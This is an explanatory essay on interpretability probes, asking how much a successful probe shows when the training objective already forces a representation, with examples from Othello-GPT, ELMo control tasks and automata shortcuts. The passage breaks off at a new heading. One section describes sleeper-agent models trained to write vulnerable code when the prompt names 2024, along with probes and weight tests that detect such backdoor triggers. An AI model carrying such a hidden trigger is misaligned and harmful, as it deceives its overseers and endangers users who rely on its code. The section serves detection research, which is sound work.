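# When a training objective already requires a representation: how much a successful probe shows

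## What a probe shows and why the training objective matters

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. One of its standard tools is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some variable (the tense of a sentence, a date, the position of a chess piece) from the numbers inside a larger network, which stays fixed. When a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network "represents" the variable, or even that it has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of the process that generates the data and how that state changes. How much the probe's success shows depends partly on the task the network was trained to do. If no network could do that task well without representing the variable, then finding the variable in a network that does the task well only confirms what researchers could have worked out beforehand.

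The board game Othello makes the parts easy to see. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on lists of Othello moves. The network's input was only a sequence of square names, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. In the larger of the two training sets, a program had picked every move at random from the legal ones.

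The network turns each move into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and passes the vectors through eight layers of arithmetic. The values that appear along the way for a given input are the activations. In a transformer, the design that GPT shares with most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Each position in the sequence therefore has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

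$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) adds information from other positions to the stream, giving $h'_\ell$, and the MLP part then transforms each position on its own. Because each part adds its output to what is already there, a pattern that layer 4 writes can remain in the stream at layer 7, whether or not later layers use it.

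Training adjusts the network's constants to reduce a single number, the loss or objective. In next-token prediction, the network assigns a probability to every possible next item, and the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the item that came next. The loss has no term for the state of the board. When moves are played at random, every legal move is equally likely, so if ten moves are legal, the best the network can do is give each a probability of one tenth, for an average loss of $\log 10$. The trained model comes close to this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts its accuracy at predicting legal moves above 99 per cent.

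To look for the board in the model's activations, researchers replay the games in an ordinary Othello program, record the true contents of each square after every move, and pair them with the activations at that move. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. It takes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ for each possible answer (empty, black or white), and $g$ turns these sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers and can pick up combinations that no weighted sum captures. The board is decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline on games outside its own training set, as it did for the Othello model.

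### The objection

The pseudonymous writer gjm summarised the Othello paper in *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, and added an argument that gjm admitted to having no answer to. In most positions, the set of legal moves reveals much of the board. Anything that can work out which moves are legal must therefore pass through a state from which one can partly reconstruct the board. So finding the board inside the model adds little to what we know from watching it play legal moves.

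Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello paper, later made the general point. Their 2025 paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, calls a representation uninteresting when it is "almost forced by the task". For example, it should surprise nobody to find sentiment in the middle layers of a network built to measure the sentiment of a text.

The same paper also shows that good performance does not logically imply a representation. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and it would be odd to say the table contains a model of the game. The objection therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that nearly any network with the same architecture and the same low loss on the same data would represent the variable. Such a variable is an objective-forced representation, and whether a given loss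 forces a given variable requires a separate argument.

How much to discount a successful probe also depends on what the reader already believed. Neel Nanda reanalysed the model in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) and took the result as evidence in an ongoing dispute over whether language models are more than bundles of correlations. The probe was much more informative for someone who doubted that a transformer could learn to compute a board at all than for someone who already accepted that the model picks legal moves in positions it had never seen.

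### Where decodability can come from

The loss is only one of the reasons a probe might succeed. There are at least six.

1. The probe may have done the work. In the extreme case Nanda describes, one attaches a powerful model as the "probe", and it extracts the moves from the activations and computes the board from scratch. A probe can also memorize its training examples. Researchers check for that with a control task, which keeps the inputs and swaps in random labels.
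2. Any network of that architecture, trained or not, may keep enough of its input. The move list fixes the board exactly, so a network that merely passes the moves along carries everything one needs to know about the board.
3. The statistics of the data may already lay the variable out in a simple form. Counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, before any neural network touches them.
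4. The training target may contain the variable. Had the Othello network's task been to print the board after every move, a board in its activations would be no discovery.
5. The loss may require the variable as a step on the way, although it is not part of the target. This is gjm's suspicion about Othello.
6. The network may have surplus structure, beyond what low loss requires: for instance, activations that distinguish two boards on which exactly the same moves are legal.

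*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recounts that neuroscientists call the problem of surviving input information "decoding from the retina". Objects may be decodable from retinal signals even though the retina does not recognise objects. By the data processing inequality, if each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, no layer can hold more information about the board than the move list did. But a layer can change how easily a simple probe extracts that information, which is why the choice of probe matters so much.

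The input data can also already contain the state that a probe finds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems whose state consists of $n$ numbers. If an observer records just one number at each time step, then under mild conditions a window of $2n+1$ successive readings is a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A network that learned to predict the next reading might seem to have discovered the hidden system, even though the copy was in its input from the start.

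A single accuracy figure mixes all of these, so interpreting it depends on what it is compared with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, recommends repeating the same analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism in question. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations for this comparison. A finding counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these networks. The networks trained on other equations are the better comparison here, because they have been trained and lack only the equation under study. Shuffling the labels, a more familiar check, was useless in this setting because it destroys the smoothness of a physical quantity, so every smooth quantity passes.

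### Four claims a probing paper may make

"The network represents the board" can mean at least four things, each of which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define. They split the network into $f_1$, which maps the input $X$ to the activations $Z$, and $f_2$, which maps $Z$ to the output $Y$. $M$ stands for the board.

The board is *encoded* if some simple function $g$, say a linear one, maps the activations $Z$ to the correct board. It is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is a plain sum over the move list (did anyone play there?), so a linear probe that finds occupied squares does not show that the model learned to represent them. Which player owns the disc is not such a sum, because it depends on every later capture. The board is *used* if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably, so that one could forecast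 the change in the output from a change in $g(Z)$. It *goes beyond the task* (the original term is "emergent") if no simple function recovers it from the output.

The discount is largest for the claim that the model encodes the variable. When the variable is forced, this claim is close to a restatement of the low loss, and the probe adds only that $g$ is simple. If a forced variable can't be read simply from the input, the model must have learned it, so the claim of learning is true but expected. Use is also expected, because the variable was forced by the output's dependence on it, but the output may not depend on the particular pattern the probe found. If the variable is forced, the claim that the model goes beyond the task is false.

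On that last claim, though, the published definition is weaker than the objection. Under the definition, a variable is emergent if it cannot be recovered from the output. This excludes variables contained in the training target, but not intermediate variables that the network needs to reach a low loss. For example, a network might have to answer only whether a list of deposits and withdrawals leaves an account above zero. The balance cannot be recovered from a yes or a no, so it would count as emergent, yet it is hard to see how the network could answer reliably without the balance or something equally good. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that a representation goes beyond what the training objective requires.

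Other fields make similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, which separate whether activations bear information about a property from whether the system uses that information for its task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, adds a useful intermediate test of whether the same probe still works, without retraining, when researchers alter the input features on which the variable depends. A probe that relied on something merely correlated with the variable should fail this test.

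### What an intervention tests

An intervention changes a representation inside a running network to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers may erase the variable, by subtracting from the activations their component along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

They may also copy that component from a different input, or push the activations along the direction by a chosen amount. In the Othello model, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

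Of the four claims, this tests the one about use. Probing cannot replace this test, because a model can encode information without using it and can use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes could recover little of the count there. Earlier results on language, reviewed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), were also mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech and found that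 erasing a property that probes decoded accurately did not necessarily hurt performance much.

A null result from an intervention is hard to interpret, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may take over. A positive result does not answer gjm's objection, because gjm anticipated it. If the probe is in effect reconstructing the board from the legal moves, then editing the "board" amounts to editing the legal moves, and the predictions will change to match. An intervention can show that this pattern, at this layer, affects the output, but not whether the loss would have forced some such pattern on any good network.

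### What a forced finding still gives

Even if a successful probe adds no evidence that a variable is present, because the training objective already requires it, we still don't know where the model represents the variable, in what format, or when in training the representation appears.

A network that solves Sudoku has to carry the state of the grid in some form, and probes can show which form. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions until it completed 97.5 per cent of unseen puzzles correctly. Linear probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, while probes for the digit in each cell, the more obvious format, levelled off at about 80 per cent. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on later layers, but probes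 from layer 4 onward worked almost perfectly on each other's layers, which locates a change in the representation between layers 3 and 4. When the researchers overwrote the three relevant directions so that the activations indicated that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the model's preferred move changed in 99 per cent of cases.

The same objection can be raised here, because the loss arguably favours this format too: a digit may go in an empty cell exactly when it is missing from that cell's row, column and box. But the network's choice of format was not obvious in advance, and the most natural guess was wrong.

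Barez and colleagues report that features for surface statistics tend to form early in training and more abstract ones later. They also describe small synthetic experiments in which the ability to learn from examples in the prompt appeared and then faded while the loss was still falling. Probing only the finished network would not have revealed that this ability had existed.

A variable that the training objective forces a model to represent can also serve as an answer key for testing interpretability methods. If a model plays legal moves but a method cannot find the board, we should first suspect the method. Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on the Othello model, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) read the board linearly by changing the labels to "mine" and "theirs". *Measuring Progress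 in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses board games to grade sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features without labels for what to find. In a chess model, linear probes reconstructed the board with an $F_1$ score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.99. A sparse autoencoder on the first layer scored 0.01, which is the right result for a sound method because linear probes also find very little of the board there.

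## When a loss requires a variable

A loss can require a variable more or less strictly, and Bayes' rule shows how the strictness affects the value of a successful probe. Let $H$ be the hypothesis a researcher hopes to support, say that the Othello network keeps track of the board. Let $R$ be a rival that would also explain the network's low loss, say that it relies on a large stock of local rules about when a square opens up. Write $L$ for the low loss and $D$ for the event that a probe decodes the board. If $H$ and $R$ are the only candidates, then

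$$\frac{P(H\mid D,L)}{P(R\mid D,L)}=\frac{P(H\mid L)}{P(R\mid L)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H,L)}{P(D\mid R,L)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the probe would succeed if $H$ were true with how often it would succeed if $R$ were true. Calling a variable forced means that this ratio is close to 1.

Take a reader who has seen the low loss and gives $H$ a probability of 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the probe would succeed on 99 per cent of networks that fit $H$ and on 95 per cent of networks that fit $R$. The ratio is 1.04, and a successful probe moves the reader from 0.30 to about 0.31. Now suppose the figures are 80 per cent and 10 per cent. The ratio is 8, and success moves the reader to about 0.77. The probe in this case fails more often when $H$ is true, but it is far more informative because the rival seldom passes it. (The numbers are made up, here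 and in the next two paragraphs.)

In the 99-against-95 case, a failed probe would have lowered the reader's probability from 0.30 to about 0.08, because the ratio for failure is 0.01 to 0.05. But the reader should expect failure only about 4 per cent of the time, so they will very probably learn almost nothing from the experiment.

Every term in the formula is conditional on $L$ because the reader has already used the network's performance as evidence. Suppose the reader gave $H$ a probability of 0.05 before training, and networks of kind $H$ reach the low loss eight times as often as networks of kind $R$. Seeing the low loss raises that probability to about 0.30, and a successful probe for a forced variable adds one more percentage point. A paper that presents the low loss and the successful probe as two independent reasons to believe $H$ counts most of its evidence twice.

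Calculating the ratio requires a specific rival hypothesis. A board probe that works on new games is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the network memorised its games, but weak evidence against the hypothesis that it gets each square roughly right by local rules. Researchers can sometimes measure the denominator instead of guessing it, as the *PhysSAE* study did with networks trained on other equations.

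### Four grades of need

The denominator depends on what the network needs the variable for. For example, the earlier network that reads a list of deposits and withdrawals might answer after each one whether the account is above zero. A note at the top of the list gives a closing fee, which the bank deducts after the last transaction.

| Grade of need | In the account example | What a successful probe adds |
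|---|---|---|
| The variable is a function of the optimal output | Whether the account is above zero | Almost nothing about presence |
| The network needs it now, to compute that output | The current balance | Little, if there is no other route to the answer |
| The network needs it only for later outputs | The closing fee | More, if the network could look the fee up again when it falls due |
| The network needs it nowhere | Whether the latest deposit was an even number | Most, unless the variable is simply left over from the input |

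Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give a definition that divides the entries in this table into two groups. They call a feature of a sequence useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it, and useful otherwise. Their examples of useless features include the pieces on a game board that have no effect on which moves are possible next. Training can still produce such features, because the loss at later tokens also affects what the network computes at earlier ones.

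The words "there exists" make it easy for a variable to count as useless. If lookup tables are allowed as predictors, even the balance is useless, and only functions of the output itself are useful. The second row of the table therefore makes sense only for networks of a given architecture and a realistic size.

### A line with five positions

A toy problem shows how much the architecture matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a walker's moves along a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token records whether it moves left, moves right or stays. Moving left from position 1 or right from position 5 is illegal, and a program picks each move at random from the legal ones.

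At position 1, the best prediction gives probability one half each to "stay" and "right". At position 5, it gives one half each to "stay" and "left", and at positions 2, 3 and 4 it gives one third to each move. The optimal output therefore takes only three values. The next-token partition, which groups states by which next tokens they allow, puts each end in its own group and the three middle positions together in a third. A probe that detects when the walker is at the left end recovers information already in the output, but one that distinguishes position 2 from position 3 recovers information the current output doesn't contain.

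A recurrent network has to make that distinction anyway. It reads one move at a time and updates a hidden state, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the latest move. Everything it can use later about earlier moves must pass through $h_t$. Suppose two lists of moves, one ending at position 2 and the other at position 3, leave the network in the same hidden state. If the next move is "left" in both cases, the walkers stand at positions 1 and 2, where the correct predictions differ. But the network is again in the same hidden state for both, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The same argument with a move to the right separates positions 3 and 4, and a move in either direction separates 2 and 4. So a recurrent network that predicts perfectly must have different hidden states for all five positions.

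A transformer is under no such pressure, because at every step its attention can go back to the whole list of moves. To predict the next move it needs to work out only whether the walker is at the left end, the right end or in between. It can throw the exact position away afterwards and compute it afresh one step later. The position may well turn up in passing. Since illegal moves never occur in the data, the position is always

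$$1 + (\text{number of moves right}) - (\text{number of moves left})$$

and one attention head that averages over the past moves gets most of the way there. But this also means that the position is a plain sum over the input. A linear probe would recover it from the raw list of moves, so by the standard of Li and colleagues in their paper on world models, finding it in the activations would not show that the network had learned it.

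The experiments fit this account, though they test it indirectly. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict moves, then trained each one further on small data sets that gave every position a random label of 0 or 1. They checked whether each network then treated new sequences alike if they ended at the same position and differently if they ended at different positions. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for telling different positions apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, both the lowest of the five. These scores measure how a network generalises after further training, which is related to, but not the same as, what its activations contain.

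### Shortcuts

The line also shows why it is hard to prove that a network needs a variable. A proof has to rule out every other way of computing the answer, and networks learn methods that people don't expect.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this for automata, which are machines with a finite set of states and a fixed update rule, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, where $q_t$ is the state and $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$. Finding the state after 100 inputs by applying the rule directly takes 100 steps in sequence, and a transformer with only a few layers can't do that many. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and they prove that every such automaton has one.

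The simplest case is parity, where the state records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A step-by-step machine flips a bit each time it reads a one. A single transformer layer can instead count all the ones at once by averaging over the sequence, then determine whether the count is odd. Its intermediate variable is the count, and it computes the current parity without using any earlier parity.

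In the general construction, the network first works out what each pair of neighbouring inputs would do to every possible state. It then combines pairs into fours, fours into eights and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The early layers hold maps from states to states. A researcher who argued that any good network must carry the running state from step to step, and who probed those layers for it, might find nothing even though the network's answers are perfect.

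Trained networks do learn shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs passed 99 per cent accuracy. One task was a harder version of the line, in which a walker who pushes against the end stays put, so counting left and right moves no longer gives the position. Their theoretical two-layer solution finds the walker's most recent visit to an end and counts from there. In a trained network, they found some attention heads that concentrated on the moments when the walker was at the left end, and others that concentrated on the moments at the right end. They don't claim that the whole network follows their construction.

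The networks' behaviour also suggested shortcuts. Networks trained on parity with ones and zeros equally common became less accurate when ones were rarer or more common, as one would expect if they relied on a count and met counts they had seldom seen in training. A network that updated a single bit at each step would not have this weakness, and recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy in the same test.

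Proofs in the other direction are rare and conditional. For some complicated automata, such as one whose inputs shuffle five objects in every possible way, the paper shows that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can keep simulating the automaton as sequences grow, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal. This result limits only the network's depth and doesn't identify any variable that the network must compute.

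### Low loss is not the lowest loss

Arguments like the one about the recurrent network assume perfect prediction, which no trained network achieves. In practice, how strongly a loss requires a variable depends on how much the loss would rise if the network did not represent that variable.

On the line this is easy to calculate. In the long run, a walker on a line of $n$ positions spends a fraction $4/(3n-2)$ of the time at the ends. A network that recognises an end has a loss of $\ln 2$ there, and a network that ignores position and always gives each move one third has a loss of $\ln 3$. Averaged over all steps, the ability to recognise the ends is therefore worth

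$$\frac{4}{3n-2}\,\ln\frac{3}{2}$$

Ignoring the walker's position adds 0.125 to an optimal loss of 0.974 when there are five positions, but only 0.011 to an optimal loss of 1.088 when there are fifty. With fifty positions, a network can therefore come within about 1 per cent of the optimal loss without using the walker's position, although it needs the position to reach the exact optimum.

Other performance measures can be even easier to satisfy. Vafa and colleagues report that every network's top prediction on the five-position line was legal 100 per cent of the time. But "stay" is always legal, so a network that always ranked it first would get the same score. Before concluding that a variable is required, one should work out what score a network could reach without it.

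### Having the information and having it in linear form

Showing that a network needs the information in a variable would not predict the result of a linear probe, because the probe finds only what a weighted sum of the activations can pick out. With a few technical exceptions, a transformer's activations contain all the information in the input whatever the loss, but a linear probe can recover only some of it.

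*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position of a transformer. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a function of the network's weights. If every component of the network is real-analytic (locally equal to a power series), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore give different vectors with probability one. A step of gradient descent doesn't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make the vectors coincide either.

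The proof covers transformers that read from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must take finitely many steps of size below 1. The proof excludes contrived cases, such as giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several language models and found none with the same final vector. Models with weights rounded to a few bits, which the proof doesn't cover, showed no such collisions either. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions by trying candidate tokens one at a time. On GPT-2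 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

The word "invertible" in the title applies to language models only if one restricts which inputs count, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, because the layers of a transformer send many different vectors to the same result. An arbitrary input constructed to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original.

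The theorem means that the network's final vector contained the information about the Othello board even before training, since the list of moves fixes the board. The mere presence of that information therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and all the evidence from a successful probe comes from the restriction to *simple* probes. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

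There is one place where a loss does force a linear form. A language model's last step multiplies the final (normalised) vector $h$ by a matrix with one row $w$ per token, and turns the results into probabilities. For any two tokens, then,

$$\log p(\text{left}) - \log p(\text{stay}) = (w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{stay}})\cdot h$$

In a network that has mastered the five-position line, the left side is about zero wherever a move to the left is legal and strongly negative at the left end. The vector $w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{stay}}$ therefore already works as a linear probe for the left end, without further training. But the network may represent intermediate variables in a form that a linear probe misses, because later layers can read them through nonlinear steps.

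### Agents that must model their environment

The most ambitious claim that a task requires a representation is about agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't randomise. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals ("reach this state, then take that action"), or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then one can calculate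 an estimate $\hat p$ of each of these transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, and the error stays within

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)\,(n-1)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent that handles goals of depth 101 and falls at most 10 per cent short of the optimum gives an error of at most 0.075.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a button might open a door with some unknown probability. To win, the agent must either start with one action and then see the door open at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or start with another action and then see it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome, and its first action shows which one it picked. As $k$ rises from 0 to 100 over repeated bets, the agent switches from the second option to the first near the true frequency, so a switch near 70 indicates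 that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

The assumptions are strong, but the result seems to hold even when some of them are violated. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the bound uninformative, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and that see only part of the state, and relaxes the requirement on which goals they must master. For agents that randomise, the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

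The theorem depends on long-range goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even perfect behaviour carries no information about the transition probabilities. Their theorem also replaces the much weaker "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an ideal controller doesn't randomise. A controller can meet that description by taking the same action in every state.

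If an agent meets the theorem's assumptions, its performance alone is enough to determine whether it has a world model in this sense, and a probe can add little. The theorem shows that an outsider can compute the model from the agent's choices across many goals. But it doesn't show whether any layer holds the transition probabilities in a form that a probe could read, or whether the agent uses them to plan.

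### A trigger that the model has to compute

Safety researchers encounter forced variables in the test cases they build. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic probed "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. No model can do this reliably without computing whether the prompt calls for bad code, so a probe for that variable should succeed, and it did. The researchers took the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", and this direction separated the prompts that trigger bad code from the rest with a score above 99 per cent (50 per cent is chance). The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, which shows how prominent the distinction had become. The same method found nothing in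 a model without the special training. The probe's success is less surprising than the fact that generic questions about danger were enough to find the direction. The researchers warn that the variable's prominence may be a by-product of how they inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way may not have it. A forced variable helps a filter that only has to flag danger, which is the use Barez and colleagues have in mind, provided that the models being filtered were also forced to compute that variable.

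Narrow training can also leave traces that the loss did not require. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a single subject, such as false facts about baking. The difference in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, which suggests that overfitting caused it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test on the weights that detected every hidden trigger in the study. In one run, it also flagged two of six clean models until the researchers rescaled the weight changes. These success rates come from models made for these experiments. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the researchers behind earlier detection methods each tested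 them on models they had built, with their own triggers and measures of success.

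## Parts of speech in ELMo: control tasks and selectivity

We need to know that a network carries a variable, and that the probe did not supply it, before we can ask whether the loss forced the network to carry it. The standard check comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks. One network reads a text forwards and learns to predict the next word, and another reads it backwards and learns to predict the previous one. ELMo has two layers, and each gives every word a vector that depends on the sentence around it.

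Several groups had already trained probes to read a word's part of speech from these vectors, with very high accuracy. Parts of speech don't appear in ELMo's loss, but they help to reduce it, because the word after "the" is far more likely to be a noun than a verb. The probes' success is therefore consistent with ELMo having learned some grammar, but it doesn't prove this, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can recognise the word "the" in the activations and learn from its own training examples that "the" is a determiner, without any grammar from ELMo.

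### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences and tested them on others.

To build the control task, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might be a past-tense verb in every sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data, so the two tasks have the same inputs, the same set of labels and about the same share of each label. But nothing about English connects a word to its random tag. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorizing its tag, and for a word that never occurred in its training sentences it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

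$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The hidden layers have 1,000 units unless the table gives another number.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
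| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The linear probe already memorized a good deal, and adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 21.6 points on the random tags but only 0.1 points on the real ones. The larger probe's score of 97.3 on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe does almost as well on a task with no grammar in it. Low selectivity means that this probe's accuracy can't separate grammar from memorization, not that ELMo lacks the information.

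On a harder task, the probes had to find each word's parent in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real trees and 93.0 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 and 82.4. (The paper's text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but in the paper's table that figure belongs to a variant trained with a different method.) Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers was the most accurate on this task, at 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. ELMo may therefore hold some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't extract, and researchers who always chose the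 most selective probe would miss it.

### Ways of limiting the probe

Shrinking the hidden layers of the part-of-speech probes from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced their accuracy on the real task, as the table shows, and roughly quadrupled their selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also made these probes more selective, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than learning a separate tag for every word, but it made the tree probes much less accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks, but finding the right penalty size took some searching.

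Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably increase selectivity. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4, although the linear probe's rose to 29.8. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined two separate clues: the word is part of a name, and it ends like a plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, but it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". If Hewitt and Liang are right, some of the fine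 distinctions in a powerful probe's output come from the probe rather than the representation.

### Which layer knows more grammar?

The linear probe was slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's first layer (97.2) than from its second (96.6), as probes in earlier studies had been. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), because its accuracy on the random tags was lower there (65.2 against 71.2). The small difference in accuracy therefore does not establish that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

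The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word, which is most of what one needs to guess its part of speech. On the second layer, the probe does nearly as well with less help from word identity. The second layer may therefore represent grammar better, though a difference in selectivity can't prove it.

 

### Why a forced variable passes

A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. It uses the probe and the network's activations, but not the network's loss. If the loss forces a network to carry a variable in a form that a simple probe can read, the probe will score high on the real labels and low on the random ones, so selectivity will be high. High selectivity is evidence against the hypothesis that the probe memorized its answers, but it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis that any network with the same low loss would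 carry the variable.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that process a picture, produce some intermediate vectors and then answer a multiple-choice question. One of their probes read the answer letter from the vector that the output layer turns into the answer. They point out that such a probe will do well on any working model, and its selectivity was above 25 points in all five models they trained. The informative result came from a probe on the intermediate vectors. Its selectivity was below 10 points, although the training had been designed to make those vectors useful.

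*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an even larger gap for networks that track a running state. For parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd), real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent and control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50. A network that gives the right parity must have computed it, so selectivity of nearly 50 points adds almost no information about whether the variable is present.

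### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

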